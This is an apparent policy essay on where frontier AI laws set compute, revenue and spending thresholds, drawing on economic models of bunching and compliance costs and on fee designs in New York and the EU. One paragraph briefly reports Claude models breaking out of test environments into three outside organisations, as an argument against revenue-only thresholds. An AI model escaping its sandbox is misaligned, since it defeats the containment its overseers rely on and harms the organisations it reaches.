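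Anthropic's framework exempts B, which trained a model with five times D's compute, because B falls $200 million short on revenue and $400 million short on research spending. D meets the revenue test and has the full set of duties. Anthropic also recommends that a regulator hold all covered models of equal capability to the same standard, but B isn't covered, so it would have no duties even if its model were as dangerous as A's. A second, lighter tier would fix this at fairly low cost, for example by requiring incident reports from any developer above 10^26 FLOP.

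### The developer that spends billions and earns nothing

How lawmakers classify C depends on whether they want to measure a developer's size or its sales. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, is a real company like C. It raised billions of dollars before it had a product.

The FRONTIER Act leaves C in the bottom tier, even though the bill counts development spending and C would have spent $6 billion in three years. The bill requires both revenue and spending, and C has no revenue. B, with $1.8 billion in spending, moves up to the middle tier. If the bill required either revenue or spending, C would move up as well.

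In the bottom tier, C has a duty to report incidents and little else. It does not have to file a release report because it has not made its model available to others. Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use would cover everything C does with its model, but the FRONTIER Act requires them only from the middle tier upward, and New York requires them only from large frontier developers. The Secretary of Commerce could still issue an emergency order suspending work on C's model if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have received no regular reports from C that might reveal such a risk.

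There is a case for exempting C, because it has no customers whom a faulty product could hurt and its compliance money comes from investors who may never see a return. A revenue condition also protects research groups that never intend to sell anything. In the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Scott Franklin praised the bill for tying coverage to large research investments so that smaller innovators avoid burdens meant for the biggest companies.

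But C is not a small innovator, and the events of 2026 make the argument about customers hard to defend. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) reports that one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Engadget reports that Anthropic's Claude models also broke out of test environments and got into three outside organisations. A model can do damage before it earns any revenue, so if the upper tiers are meant to control catastrophic risk, a developer with $2 billion a year to spend should not escape them by selling nothing. C's finances may justify a lower fee or a later payment date, but not dropping the quarterly reports.

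### Revenue, training cost or research spending

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI start-ups, argues for dividing developers by revenue. Auditors already check revenue, and it rises when a company has customers who can help pay for compliance. A start-up that has spent most of its money on one big training run may have little left for a legal department, and a revenue test gives it time to grow.

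Revenue is a poor guide to danger, as C shows, and also when a developer gives its model away. If B published its weights for free and its revenue fell to $40 million over three years, the FRONTIER Act would move it down a tier even though it could no longer recall the model. A model can also be in wide use for most of a year before the previous year's accounts put its developer in the upper tier. A revenue test is therefore a reasonable way to decide who pays or gets extra time, but a weak way to decide whose models need testing.

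Training cost is more closely tied to the model itself. Casper, Bailey and Schreier favour separate triggers for cost and compute, which help most if meeting either one is enough. A cost trigger would catch a developer that spends heavily on expert-written data and reaches a high level of capability with modest compute. A compute trigger would catch one that uses very cheap chips to run a huge number of operations at low cost. If the law requires both, as SB 1047 did, a developer can avoid coverage by staying below either threshold. The drawback of an either-or rule is that it covers more developers, including some that are merely inefficient.

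Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would base the trigger for regulation on the company rather than the model, and suggest using its spending on AI research and development as the measure. They argue for this partly because training methods change quickly. A law that defines dangerous models by one technical feature goes out of date when developers find another route to the same capability, but the developers at the frontier are still likely to be the ones spending the most on research. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that many risks come from how a company behaves as a whole, such as how well it guards its secrets and how it uses unreleased models, and a rule that begins when a product ships will miss those risks.

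A research spending threshold classifies C correctly, and it would still work if no single training run were very large. But a $1 billion threshold would miss B, which spends $600 million a year and has a 2×10^26 FLOP model. It could also include a company that spends more than $1 billion on self-driving cars and never builds a general-purpose model. Adding a low compute threshold, as Anthropic's framework does at 10^25 FLOP, easily excludes that company. Including B is harder, because any spending threshold low enough to do so will also include more companies with little money to spare.

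The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on security and evaluation along with training. A developer that has spent $980 million over 36 months could therefore move into the middle tier by spending another $30 million on safety tests. Few companies would skimp on testing for that reason alone, but a spending threshold could avoid creating the incentive by excluding safety work, as Casper and colleagues' accounting principles do.

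Of these measures, research spending seems the best basis for deciding which companies owe company-wide duties such as security and internal-use reports, while revenue seems better for setting fees. Neither identifies which models a regulator should examine, and every American regime still relies on compute for that.

### What the training-compute disclosure does to a 10^26 threshold

Kaplan's disclosure in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models fell below 10^26 FLOP made that reliance harder to defend. Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post. New York's law also counts those operations, but they are already in Anthropic's figure, so counting them would not bring the models above 10^26 FLOP.

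According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, Kaplan also expects that a developer might remain at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. The reason is that better algorithms have contributed more to recent capability gains than larger runs have.

Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, guesses that Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26 and that some of the Opus models just below them did not. If so, the threshold covers Anthropic's top models but misses others that were at or near the frontier when they came out, which is a serious failure for a test meant to define the frontier.

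The legal effect depends on whether a duty applies to the company or to the model. In New York, a company becomes a frontier developer by training one model above 10^26 FLOP, and that status doesn't expire. If A's next model is better than its current one but takes only 8×10^25 FLOP to train, A is still a large frontier developer because of the old model, so it must still publish a framework and register. But the framework has to cover only *frontier* models, and the new model isn't one. A can release the new model without a transparency report and doesn't have to report critical incidents involving it. The law wouldn't apply at all to a rival with the same $20 billion in revenue that had never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP.

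Modest progress in training would let all four invented developers build equally capable models that the state laws and the FRONTIER Act don't cover, because those laws apply only above 10^26 FLOP. Nesov estimates that training improvements that became available in 2026 let a developer reach the same capability with about a third of the compute. A could then rebuild its model with 10^26 FLOP, B and C with about 6.7×10^25, and D with 1.3×10^25. All four models would still be above the 10^25 threshold in the EU and in Anthropic's framework.

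Developers usually apply efficiency gains to training better models rather than rebuilding old ones with less compute, and some will keep using more than 10^26 operations. But the 10^26 threshold has little margin. If training became three times as efficient, developers could match the capability of A's present model without exceeding the threshold. A 10^25 threshold would cover that capability until training became thirty times as efficient.

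Lowering the threshold covers more models, about eighteen instead of three by CSIS's count. The number also grows over time, and Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope with that growth or keep raising the threshold. The December disclosure is a reason to lower it instead. Regulators have reason to raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper, to keep the number of developers manageable, but also to lower it as algorithms improve, so that it still covers dangerous models.

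A test based on revenue or spending can relieve much of that tension. If compute alone decides who has the full duties, a threshold of 10^25 could burden dozens of small developers. If the full duties also require $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending, the lower threshold adds few companies to the top tier. Of the four, only D, which earns $600 million a year, would join that tier under state law. B and C would keep the lighter duties they already have. A state with a revenue test can therefore lower its threshold to 10^25 at modest cost, although developers new to its lighter tier would have to publish release reports and report incidents.

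Some governments could change their thresholds more quickly than others. The EU's Commission can raise or lower its threshold, and the AI Act names algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. New York's regulator may recommend changes in a yearly report that starts in 2028, but the legislature would have to enact them. The FRONTIER Act requires a federal official to review the thresholds at least every two years, take better algorithms into account, and set each threshold at the level that best captures the developers who pose catastrophic risk. But the official may only increase the thresholds. If 10^26 is already too high, the official would have to publish a review of the problem but could not fix it without Congress. Changing "increase" to "adjust" in that clause would let the official lower the thresholds too.

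In the longer run, legislators may need to replace compute with a measure of capability, as Anthropic's framework suggests. Kaplan's disclosure came during a debate about what that measure should be. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories set common limits using a model's loss at the end of pre-training. A regulator could measure this loss before it could run most capability tests, though not as early as it could estimate compute. But models with similar losses can still differ in capability. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4o scored 127, because reinforcement learning had improved o1 in ways that the loss could not reflect.

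Kaplan adds that a developer could make a model's loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers don't pay for low loss. Making a finished model score worse on broad capability tests is harder, because the developer would have to sell a weaker product or lie about the results. That favours using tests of finished models to decide which ones need the strictest safeguards. But nobody can run those tests before training starts, so a law would still need a compute threshold, perhaps 10^25, to determine when developers should prepare their security and safety plans.

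## Where to set the line when compliance costs differ

A regulator choosing a compute threshold, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, should aim to cover a developer when the expected harm the rule prevents exceeds the developer's compliance cost plus the cost of supervising that developer. The benefit includes only the harm prevented, so if a model would cause $50 million of expected harm and the rule would prevent a tenth of it, the benefit is $5 million.

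### One line for two kinds of developer

Suppose the harm avoided, H, is $1 million for every 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Write C for a developer's compliance cost and S for the cost of supervising it, which is $1 million. Covering a developer is worthwhile once its compute, in units of 10^25 FLOP, passes this point:

line = (C + S) / H

The law's threshold should therefore be 5×10^25 FLOP for a developer with a compliance cost of $4 million and 10^26 FLOP for one with a cost of $9 million.

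A regulator who can't tell the two kinds of developer apart has to set one line for both. Suppose each kind is spread evenly over sizes, with one developer for every 10^25 FLOP. The table shows the mistakes the regulator would make with each of three possible lines.

| Single line | Low-cost developers wrongly exempted | High-cost developers wrongly covered | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10^25 | None | From 5×10^25 to 10^26 | $12.5 million |
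| 7.5×10^25 | From 5×10^25 to 7.5×10^25 | From 7.5×10^25 to 10^26 | $6.25 million |
| 10^26 | From 5×10^25 to 10^26 | None | $12.5 million |

The best line is 7.5×10^25. It exempts a low-cost developer with a 7×10^25 model, although covering that model would prevent $7 million of harm for $5 million. It also requires a high-cost developer with an 8×10^25 model to comply, which costs society $10 million and prevents only $8 million of harm. Moving the line would gain nothing, because at exactly 7.5×10^25 the $2.5 million lost by exempting one more low-cost developer equals the $2.5 million saved by exempting one more high-cost developer.

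Putting the average compliance cost, $6.5 million, into the formula gives the same answer. If three-quarters of the developers had low costs, the average would be $5.25 million and the best line would be 6.25×10^25. The relevant average is among developers near the line, because A's costs don't affect whether to cover a company a quarter of its size.

About ten developers lie between the two ideal lines in this example, so the $6.25 million loss averages roughly $625,000 each. The $6.25 million is the most a regulator could gain by learning every developer's costs, and a scheme for finding them out would have to cost less than that. The loss quadruples if the difference in costs doubles, so such a scheme is worth more where costs vary widely.

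With the invented compliance costs from the first section, the rule covers A, B and C and exempts D. Covering D would prevent $4 million of harm but cost $11.4 million, including supervision. By the Future Society's method, however, D's compliance cost was only about $1.3 million, low enough that the law should cover it. The test does not depend on ability to pay. A, the richest of the four, passes by only $4 million, while B passes by $8.4 million.

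The harm figure is even less certain than the costs. If the rule prevented $2 million of harm per 10^25 FLOP, the best single line would fall to 3.75×10^25 FLOP, just below D's model. If developers learned to reach the same capability with a third of the compute, each operation would account for three times as much harm, and the line should fall to 2.5×10^25 FLOP. Harm may also rise in jumps as models gain particular abilities, in which case no formula that assumes constant harm per FLOP will place the line well.

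### What tax thresholds add

Economists studied this problem long before AI laws existed. In *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, Brock and Evans (1985) analysed rules that are less strict for smaller firms. They found that when compliance is relatively cheaper for large firms, tiers can sometimes make some people better off and nobody worse off. The regulator in their model uses taxes to discourage harm. Unlike an AI regulator, it can also observe each firm's type, as Kaplow (2017) points out in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*.

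Keen and Mintz (2004), in *The optimal threshold for a value-added tax*, derived a simple rule for the level of sales at which a business should have to charge value-added tax (VAT). Kanbur and Keen (2014), in *Thresholds, Informality, and Partitions of Compliance*, restate it for a tax on a firm's whole income. In the notation used here, with T for the tax rate and δ for the value of a dollar of public money relative to a private one, it is:

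threshold = (C + δS) / ((δ − 1)T)

The formula again divides the costs by the benefit per unit of size. But a tax only moves money from a business to the government, so society gains only the extra value of the money being in public hands. If δ is 1.2, society gains $200,000 from a $1 million tax payment, compared with the full $1 million from a safety rule that prevents $1 million of harm. The case for generous exemptions is therefore stronger for taxes than for safety rules.

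Exemptions can still be very good value where small firms contribute little. *Value-Added Taxes and Small Business* (Gale, Gelfond and Krupkin, 2016) describes an application of the Keen–Mintz approach to a hypothetical American VAT of 10%. The best threshold was $200,000 in sales, which would exempt about 43 million businesses and save $28.1 billion a year in administration and compliance costs. The best threshold rose to $600,000 at a 5% tax rate and fell to $90,000 at 20%, because the government loses more revenue on each exempt sale when the rate is higher. Yet Gale and colleagues found no correlation between tax rates and thresholds across rich countries, and suspected politics explained this.

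### When developers can shrink to avoid the rule

A developer just above the line can train a smaller model to get below it, an option the analysis so far has left out. In Kaplow's model, this option changes the role of compliance costs.

Firms in the model differ in productivity, which the regulator can't observe, and every unit they produce does some harm. A firm that produces more than an exempt quantity has to adopt a safer method, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the harm from each unit. The method has a fixed cost and an extra cost per unit. The most productive firms comply and produce well above that quantity. Moderately productive firms produce exactly the exempt quantity, and the least productive ones stay below it, as they would without any rule.

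Suppose each 10^25 FLOP of compute causes $1.5 million of expected harm in an exempt model and $0.5 million in a regulated one, so the rule still prevents $1 million of harm per 10^25 FLOP. Suppose also that each 10^25 FLOP earns its developer $2 million in profit, and that the line is at 7.5×10^25. A low-cost developer planning a model of 9.5×10^25 loses $4 million either way, whether it complies or cuts 2×10^25 FLOP to reach the line. Low-cost developers planning models between 7.5×10^25 and 9.5×10^25 will therefore shrink them to 7.5×10^25, and so will high-cost developers planning models of up to 1.2×10^26.

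If the developer at 9.5×10^25 shrinks, its saving on compliance exactly cancels its lost profit. The net cost to society is the increase in harm, from $4.75 million to $11.25 million, less the $1 million saved on supervision. This explains Kaplow's surprising result that higher compliance costs need not justify a higher exemption. Raising the exemption spares a few more firms the cost of complying, but those firms give up profits of equal value to qualify. Compliance costs therefore affect the best exemption only indirectly, by changing which firms are on the margin and how many cluster at the line.

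The worked example makes the indirect effect visible. Write m for the profit from each extra 10^25 FLOP. Raising the line releases more developers from the rule, and it also lets those clustered at the line, whose plans span a range of C/m, train slightly larger models. Adding up the gains and losses for evenly spread plans gives:

best line = (S + C(1 − H/m)) / H

When m is very large, no developer shrinks its models and the formula reduces to the original rule. At m = $2 million, each extra dollar of compliance cost raises the line only half as much as under that rule, and the best single line drops from 7.5×10^25 to 4.25×10^25. At m = $1 million, compliance cost no longer affects the line. Below that, higher compliance costs favour a lower line, because the models that developers would train while exempt do more harm than they are worth.

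Kaplow also shows that having no exemption can be best, however expensive compliance is. If unregulated output is harmful enough, an exemption does damage by attracting small producers that could not have survived under the rule. But when regulation leaves most of the harm in place, a firm that shrinks to qualify for the exemption can do less damage than it would as a large regulated firm.

Tax models tend to support the opposite conclusion. According to Kanbur and Keen, the best threshold in Keen and Mintz's simulations was higher when firms could shrink to stay below it. A business that limits its sales to avoid VAT produces less of something useful, and a higher threshold lets it grow. But if a higher compute threshold lets an exempt AI developer grow, the extra output may be dangerous as well as useful.

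Kaplow proposes charging developers for the harm itself, at different rates for exempt and regulated output. In the example, exempt developers would pay $1.5 million per 10^25 FLOP, and regulated developers would pay $0.5 million per 10^25 FLOP plus the cost of supervision. Developers with low compliance costs would then volunteer for regulation from 5×10^25 FLOP, and those with high costs from 10^26 FLOP. These are the ideal thresholds for the two groups, and the regulator wouldn't need to know any developer's costs to achieve them. But it would need to know the harm per operation, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

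### Evidence that firms stay below the line

In France, a company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee, create a profit-sharing plan and follow stricter procedures for mass dismissals. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) measures the effect of these rules using tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007. Its main results cover about 200,000 manufacturers.

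The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases. The French data had a bulge from about 46 to 49 employees, a sharp drop at 50, and fewer firms than expected at every larger size. Economists call a cluster below a threshold bunching. Garicano and colleagues fitted a model to the bulge and the shortfall above it, and estimated that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most, while small firms gained.

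The bunching is clear, but the estimated size of the loss depends heavily on the economic model. Much of the 3.4% comes from unemployment caused by rigid French wages, which has no parallel among AI developers. The calculation also counts lost output but omits any benefits from the safety committees. And the drop at 50 was less distinct in payroll records than in tax records, so some of the bunching may reflect how firms reported their size.

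Other thresholds have had similar effects. Gale and colleagues cite evidence that firms clustered below the VAT thresholds in Japan and Finland. Kaplow cites research showing that US companies stayed small to avoid stricter securities reporting, and that their reports were worse than those of companies slightly above the threshold. The worse reports matter for safety rules because they suggest that exempt firms did not voluntarily provide the same protection.

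Exempt firms sometimes comply voluntarily. In Australia, 37% of businesses had sales below the VAT threshold in 2010–11, but 92% of all businesses registered, according to Gale and colleagues. Registration can win orders from business customers, who can reclaim the tax they pay. An AI developer whose corporate customers insist on safety reports would have a similar reason to comply even if it were exempt.

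### Would AI developers bunch?

Nobody could repeat the French study on the eighteen or so models that CSIS counted above 10^25 FLOP, because in so small a sample one unusual training run could look like a bulge. A regulator can, however, investigate why a developer stops at 9.8×10^25 FLOP.

The largest developers have little reason to shrink their models to stay below the threshold. At Heim and Koessler's prices, A would save about $140 million on chips and at most $25 million on compliance by cutting its model from 3×10^26 to just under 10^26 FLOP. But if the weaker model reduced A's revenue by 5%, A would lose $1 billion.

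A developer near the line faces a much easier choice. Suppose D planned to train its next model with 1.05×10^26 FLOP. It could cut the run by 5% to stay outside the American frontier laws and avoid a compliance bill of about $10 million. Its customers would probably not notice the difference. Even before counting the savings on compliance, a developer that has chosen the most profitable size for its model loses almost no profit by making it slightly smaller.

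Cutting training compute also reduces harm less reliably than cutting a factory's output. In Kaplow's model, a firm that cuts its output does less harm than if it produced more in the same way. An AI developer can cut training compute by using a better algorithm, or by shifting computation to when the model answers questions, and still produce an equally dangerous model. The developer then escapes the rule without reducing harm. This makes bunching more worrying for AI than the French evidence alone would suggest, even if only one or two developers do it.

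A revenue line gives developers less room to avoid compliance by staying below it. If a developer keeps half of each extra dollar as profit, avoiding a $10 million compliance bill is worth giving up at most $20 million in sales. With the line at $500 million, only developers with revenue between $500 million and $520 million would have a reason to hold back sales, and some could get under the line by postponing a few contracts until January.

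### Cliffs and gradual phase-ins

Bunching happens because a small increase in size brings a large increase in cost. Kanbur and Keen distinguish a "notch", where crossing the line makes a firm liable on everything it earns, from a "kink", where it pays only on the amount above the line. Most VATs have notches, while most personal income taxes have kinks. Kanbur and Keen add that a fixed compliance cost creates a notch even when the tax itself rises smoothly.

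A fee can start at zero and rise with each additional dollar of revenue, but a developer must write a whole safety framework even if its model is only 3% over the threshold. This limits how gradual an AI safety rule can be.

Lawmakers can instead spread the obligations over several thresholds. Suppose a set of obligations costing $10 million starts at 10^26 FLOP and, as before, each 10^25 FLOP is worth $2 million in profit. Developers planning to use between 10^26 and 1.5×10^26 FLOP would cut back to stay below the threshold, some by as much as 5×10^25 FLOP. If incident reporting ($1 million) started at 5×10^25 FLOP, the framework and testing ($4 million) at 10^26, and an outside audit ($5 million) at 2×10^26, no developer would cut more than 2.5×10^25 FLOP. If developers' planned compute were evenly spread, the total compute given up would fall by 58%.

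Three lines also have drawbacks. Developers between 5×10^25 and 10^26 take on a new duty, and those between 10^26 and 2×10^26 no longer face the audit. A run of small steps can also discourage growth without producing an obvious bulge. In Portugal, labour rules begin at many different firm sizes, and Kaplow quotes a study concluding that a gradual accumulation of individually small costs held back productive firms there.

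A light burden below the main line has a similar effect to adding a step. Wei and Wen (2023) model a country where small firms pay a tax on sales and larger ones a tax on profits. The best sales tax rate is a compromise, because a high rate drives small firms underground and a low one encourages firms to hold down their sales to stay under the line. By the same logic, if a lighter tier already costs an AI developer $3 million, crossing into a $10 million tier adds only $7 million.

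A phase-in over time does less to prevent bunching, because a developer that gets a year's grace after crossing the line still faces the same cost later. At a 10% discount rate, delaying a $10 million cost by a year is worth about $900,000 to the developer. The delay also leaves its newest and largest model without the safeguards for a year. A short grace period makes sense for hiring auditors and writing documents, but it is a poor way to ease testing or security duties.

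### When a weak rule lowers safety

A threshold for model developers also affects the companies that build on their models. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found that a mild safety rule aimed only at these downstream companies can leave products less safe than no rule.

In the simplest version of the model, a provider builds a general-purpose AI model and makes it safer. A specialist, such as a medical software company, raises its safety further and sells the product, which earns more the safer it is. The two companies agree how to split the revenue before either invests, and each pays a cost equal to the square of the improvement it makes.

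Suppose revenue equals the final safety level, and the provider and specialist split it equally. Without a rule, the provider raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5. Suppose the law then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.38. Although the product already exceeds that level, the rule lets the provider invest nothing and leave the specialist to reach 0.38 alone. The provider's profit rises slightly, from 0.1875 to 0.19, while the specialist's falls to about 0.046, which is still better than leaving the market. Final safety drops by almost a quarter.

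Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule has this effect however the two companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. A stronger rule on both companies can help everyone. If the law requires the provider to reach 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Without the law, neither could trust the other to invest that much.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that a legal minimum for safety training never backfires by leading the AI provider to invest less. In the model, one provider serves several competing firms, which bear the cost of accidents such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice. More safety training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns, and each additional training example costs the same. Each firm therefore has a target for total safety training and makes up any shortfall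 the provider leaves. A legal minimum below the target changes nothing. A minimum above it raises safety, unless it is so strict that firms stop using the model.

The two models differ mainly in how the downstream company reacts when the provider cuts back. In the example from Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated specialist adds 0.25 whatever it receives, because its cost depends only on its own improvement. A provider that does less therefore ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. The legal minimum reduces that loss by forcing the specialist to fill part of the gap. In Tsoy's model, firms fill the gap without being required to, so a weak rule gives the provider no new opportunity to cut back.

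The timing of the bargain also matters. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the provider keeps its agreed share even if it leaves all the work to the specialist, whereas in Tsoy's model it negotiates its fee after investing, so it earns less if it leaves firms with more to do. Tsoy attributes the different result to the earlier model's quadratic costs and its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining.

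Tsoy's assumptions seem more realistic for everyday errors, which a firm can keep reducing with more examples from its own business. But Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. A medical software company probably can't remove a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, and would bear only a fraction of the damage, so it has little reason to make up for a careless provider. Laufer and colleagues' result doesn't transfer easily either, since it depends on a provider that already invests in safety because the market rewards it. If customers pay nothing extra for protection against catastrophe, there may be little voluntary safety work for a weak rule to displace.

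Rules on the provider look safer in both models. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for the provider never reduces total safety investment unless it drives the provider out of the market. In a numerical example with three specialists, Laufer and colleagues found that such a standard slightly raised safety in all three fields, while a rule on the specialists alone lowered it in two. Regulators should avoid using a compute threshold that exempts a provider like D while applying a weak product standard to the hospitals' software suppliers that use its model. If D would respond by cutting its own safety work, covering D prevents more harm than one would expect from its compute, and the threshold should be lower.

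## How a regulator's costs are divided into fees

Supervising the developers above any compute threshold costs money. The earlier examples put that cost at $1 million per developer but didn't specify who pays it. Taxpayers can pay, or the legislature can charge the supervised companies, which requires a formula for dividing the cost among them.

### Recovering costs and charging for harm

A regulator sets supervisory fees by dividing its budget among developers, whereas it bases a charge for harm on the damage each developer is likely to do, regardless of its own spending. Kaplow's proposal combined the two. At the earlier rate of $0.5 million per 10^25 FLOP for regulated developers, A would pay $15 million for the harm charge alone, B and C $10 million each, and D $2 million. The total of $37 million would match the regulator's budget only by coincidence.

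Suppose the regulator needs $12 million a year and splits it according to training compute. If A then leaves the market, B's fee rises from $3.2 million to $5.5 million, although its model is no more dangerous than before. B's harm charge would have stayed at $10 million. If the regulator did the same work for half the money, every fee would halve while the harm stayed the same. A cost-recovery fee therefore gives developers little reason to build safer models. It should be judged on whether it funds the regulator reliably and splits the bill reasonably.

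### New York's "pro rata shares"

Section 1428 of New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, in force from January 1, 2027, directs the Department of Financial Services to recover the cost of administering the law by assessing large frontier developers "in pro rata shares". It doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. The wording would allow shares based on revenue, research spending or training compute, and arguably equal shares too.

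DIGIT, the office that runs the law, can settle the question by regulation. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, by November 2026 the state had opened a registration portal and set quarterly deadlines for risk summaries. The article mentions assessment payments but gives no formula for them. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, which covers the state's September announcement, doesn't give one either. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have to register before they know how the state will calculate their share of the costs.

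The total charged to developers is also uncertain. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. The assessments need not cover any work that the centre funds itself.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. After a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file the statement or to correct false information in it. A full year of fines would total $365,000, which is small compared with a fee of several million dollars.

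The office can levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed" on a company that doesn't pay on time, but the law sets no daily fine. That amount could be a penalty on top of the debt, so the company would owe double, or only the debt itself, in which case paying late would cost almost nothing. The ban on operating is a much stronger threat, but a state spokesperson declined to tell reporters how New York would enforce the law against companies that don't register.

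Of the four hypothetical developers, only A is a large frontier developer under New York law, so A would pay the whole budget under any formula. The formula matters only once a second developer becomes liable.

### Splitting $12 million four ways

Suppose all four developers are liable and the regulator needs $12 million. The table shows what each would pay, in millions of dollars.

| Basis for the fee | A | B | C | D |
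|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Revenue | 11.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| R&D spending | 10.0 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Training compute | 4.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.6 |

Equal shares are simple, and they can be defended on the grounds that reading a safety framework takes a similar amount of time whoever wrote it. But a $3 million share is 0.75% of D's R&D budget and 0.02% of A's. Equal shares also reward mergers. If A bought D, the combined company would owe $4 million instead of the $6 million the two owed separately, and B and C would each pay $1 million more.

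Basing fees on revenue matches them to ability to pay, at least for companies that sell something. It charges C nothing and rewards a developer for giving its model away. It also makes the regulator depend on A, which pays 96% of the budget. If A left, D's fee would rise from about $0.3 million to $8 million, and B's from $0.2 million to $4 million.

If fees are based on R&D spending, C pays a fee, and every developer pays the same share of its research budget, about 0.07%. Companies that can relabel research as something else, such as customer support, pay less. Unless the rules exclude safety testing, doing more of it raises a developer's fee slightly. An extra $30 million of testing would add about $19,000 to B's fee.

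Basing fees on training compute rewards efficient training, because a developer that reaches the same capability with a third of the compute pays a smaller fee, even though its model takes just as long to examine. B would pay nearly nineteen times as much on this basis as on the revenue basis.

None of these incentives is strong. If A used another 10^26 FLOP for its next model, renting the chips would cost about $70 million at Heim and Koessler's prices, while A's compute-based fee would rise by about $0.85 million. Few developers would change their plans because of that increase, so the choice of basis mostly affects who pays.

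I would expect a flat charge combined with a revenue basis to work better than any single row of the table.

If each developer paid $250,000 and the other $11 million were divided in proportion to revenue, A would pay $10.8 million, B $0.4 million, C $0.25 million and D $0.6 million. C would then contribute toward its own supervision, and D's fee would be only 0.14% of its R&D budget. The regulator would still depend on A for most of its funding. If A left, a limit on how fast any developer's fee can rise would protect B and D, with public money covering the shortfall.

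### The EU's fee for large online platforms

The EU already charges a fee of this kind under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms and search engines. The European Commission supervises services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and charges their providers for that supervision. It designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, according to *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026). Rijo (2026) puts ChatGPT's EU users at 159 million in *Explaining VLOSE*.

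The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) explains the calculation. The Commission estimates its supervision costs for the coming year and divides them among the services:

basic amount = total cost × (T × U) / (sum of T × U for all services)

U is the service's average number of monthly users in the EU, and T is the fraction of the year for which the service counts as designated. The Commission then caps each provider's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous financial year, using the group's profit if the provider belongs to a group with consolidated accounts. A provider that made a loss therefore pays nothing.

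When a provider's fee is waived or capped, the other providers cover the shortfall. Suppose three services with 200 million, 100 million and 100 million users share €40 million. Their basic amounts are €20 million, €10 million and €10 million. If the third provider made a loss and pays nothing, the other two split its €10 million two to one and owe €26.7 million and €13.3 million. If the second provider's cap is €12 million, the remaining €1.3 million moves to the first, which pays €28 million. To claim the cap, a provider has to show its accounts. Under a draft of the regulation, the European Commission (2023) would have presumed that the fee of a provider that sent no accounts was below its cap.

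This design suits a group of highly profitable companies, but it would fail for the four AI developers. Even if A and D had no expenses apart from research, A's profit would be $5 billion and its cap $2.5 million, while D's profit would be $200 million and its cap $100,000. B and C spend more than they earn, so they would pay nothing. The regulator would collect at most $2.6 million of its $12 million in costs, and no developer would be below its cap to pay the rest.

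The rule for loss-makers could soon apply to ChatGPT. A service starts to count toward the fee four months after the Commission notifies its provider, so OpenAI would owe a fee for at most a few days of 2026. From 2027, ChatGPT's basic amount would be large because of its user numbers. But if OpenAI's group had made a loss in the previous year, companies such as Meta and Google would pay for supervising ChatGPT.

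In 2025 the Commission charged a modest €54.8 million in total, a little over €2 million per service, and every provider paid on time, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The Commission had expected to spend €58.2 million on supervision that year but spent €42.6 million, partly because it hired staff later than planned. The €15.7 million surplus will reduce the estimate for 2027, but because providers paid in advance, one that leaves the system before the adjustment may not benefit from it.

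### The dispute over counting users

Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees in court. The Commission had calculated the fees by applying one method to every service, using estimates of user numbers from two outside companies, SensorTower and Similarweb. It argued that the providers' own figures were hard to compare because providers counted users in different ways and some kept their methods confidential.

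On September 10, 2025, the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, annulled the 2023 fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on procedural grounds. The Commission had attached its counting method to the individual fee decisions, but it should have put a method that applies to everyone in a "delegated act". The Commission has to consult national experts before it adopts a delegated act, and the European Parliament or the Council can object before the act takes effect.

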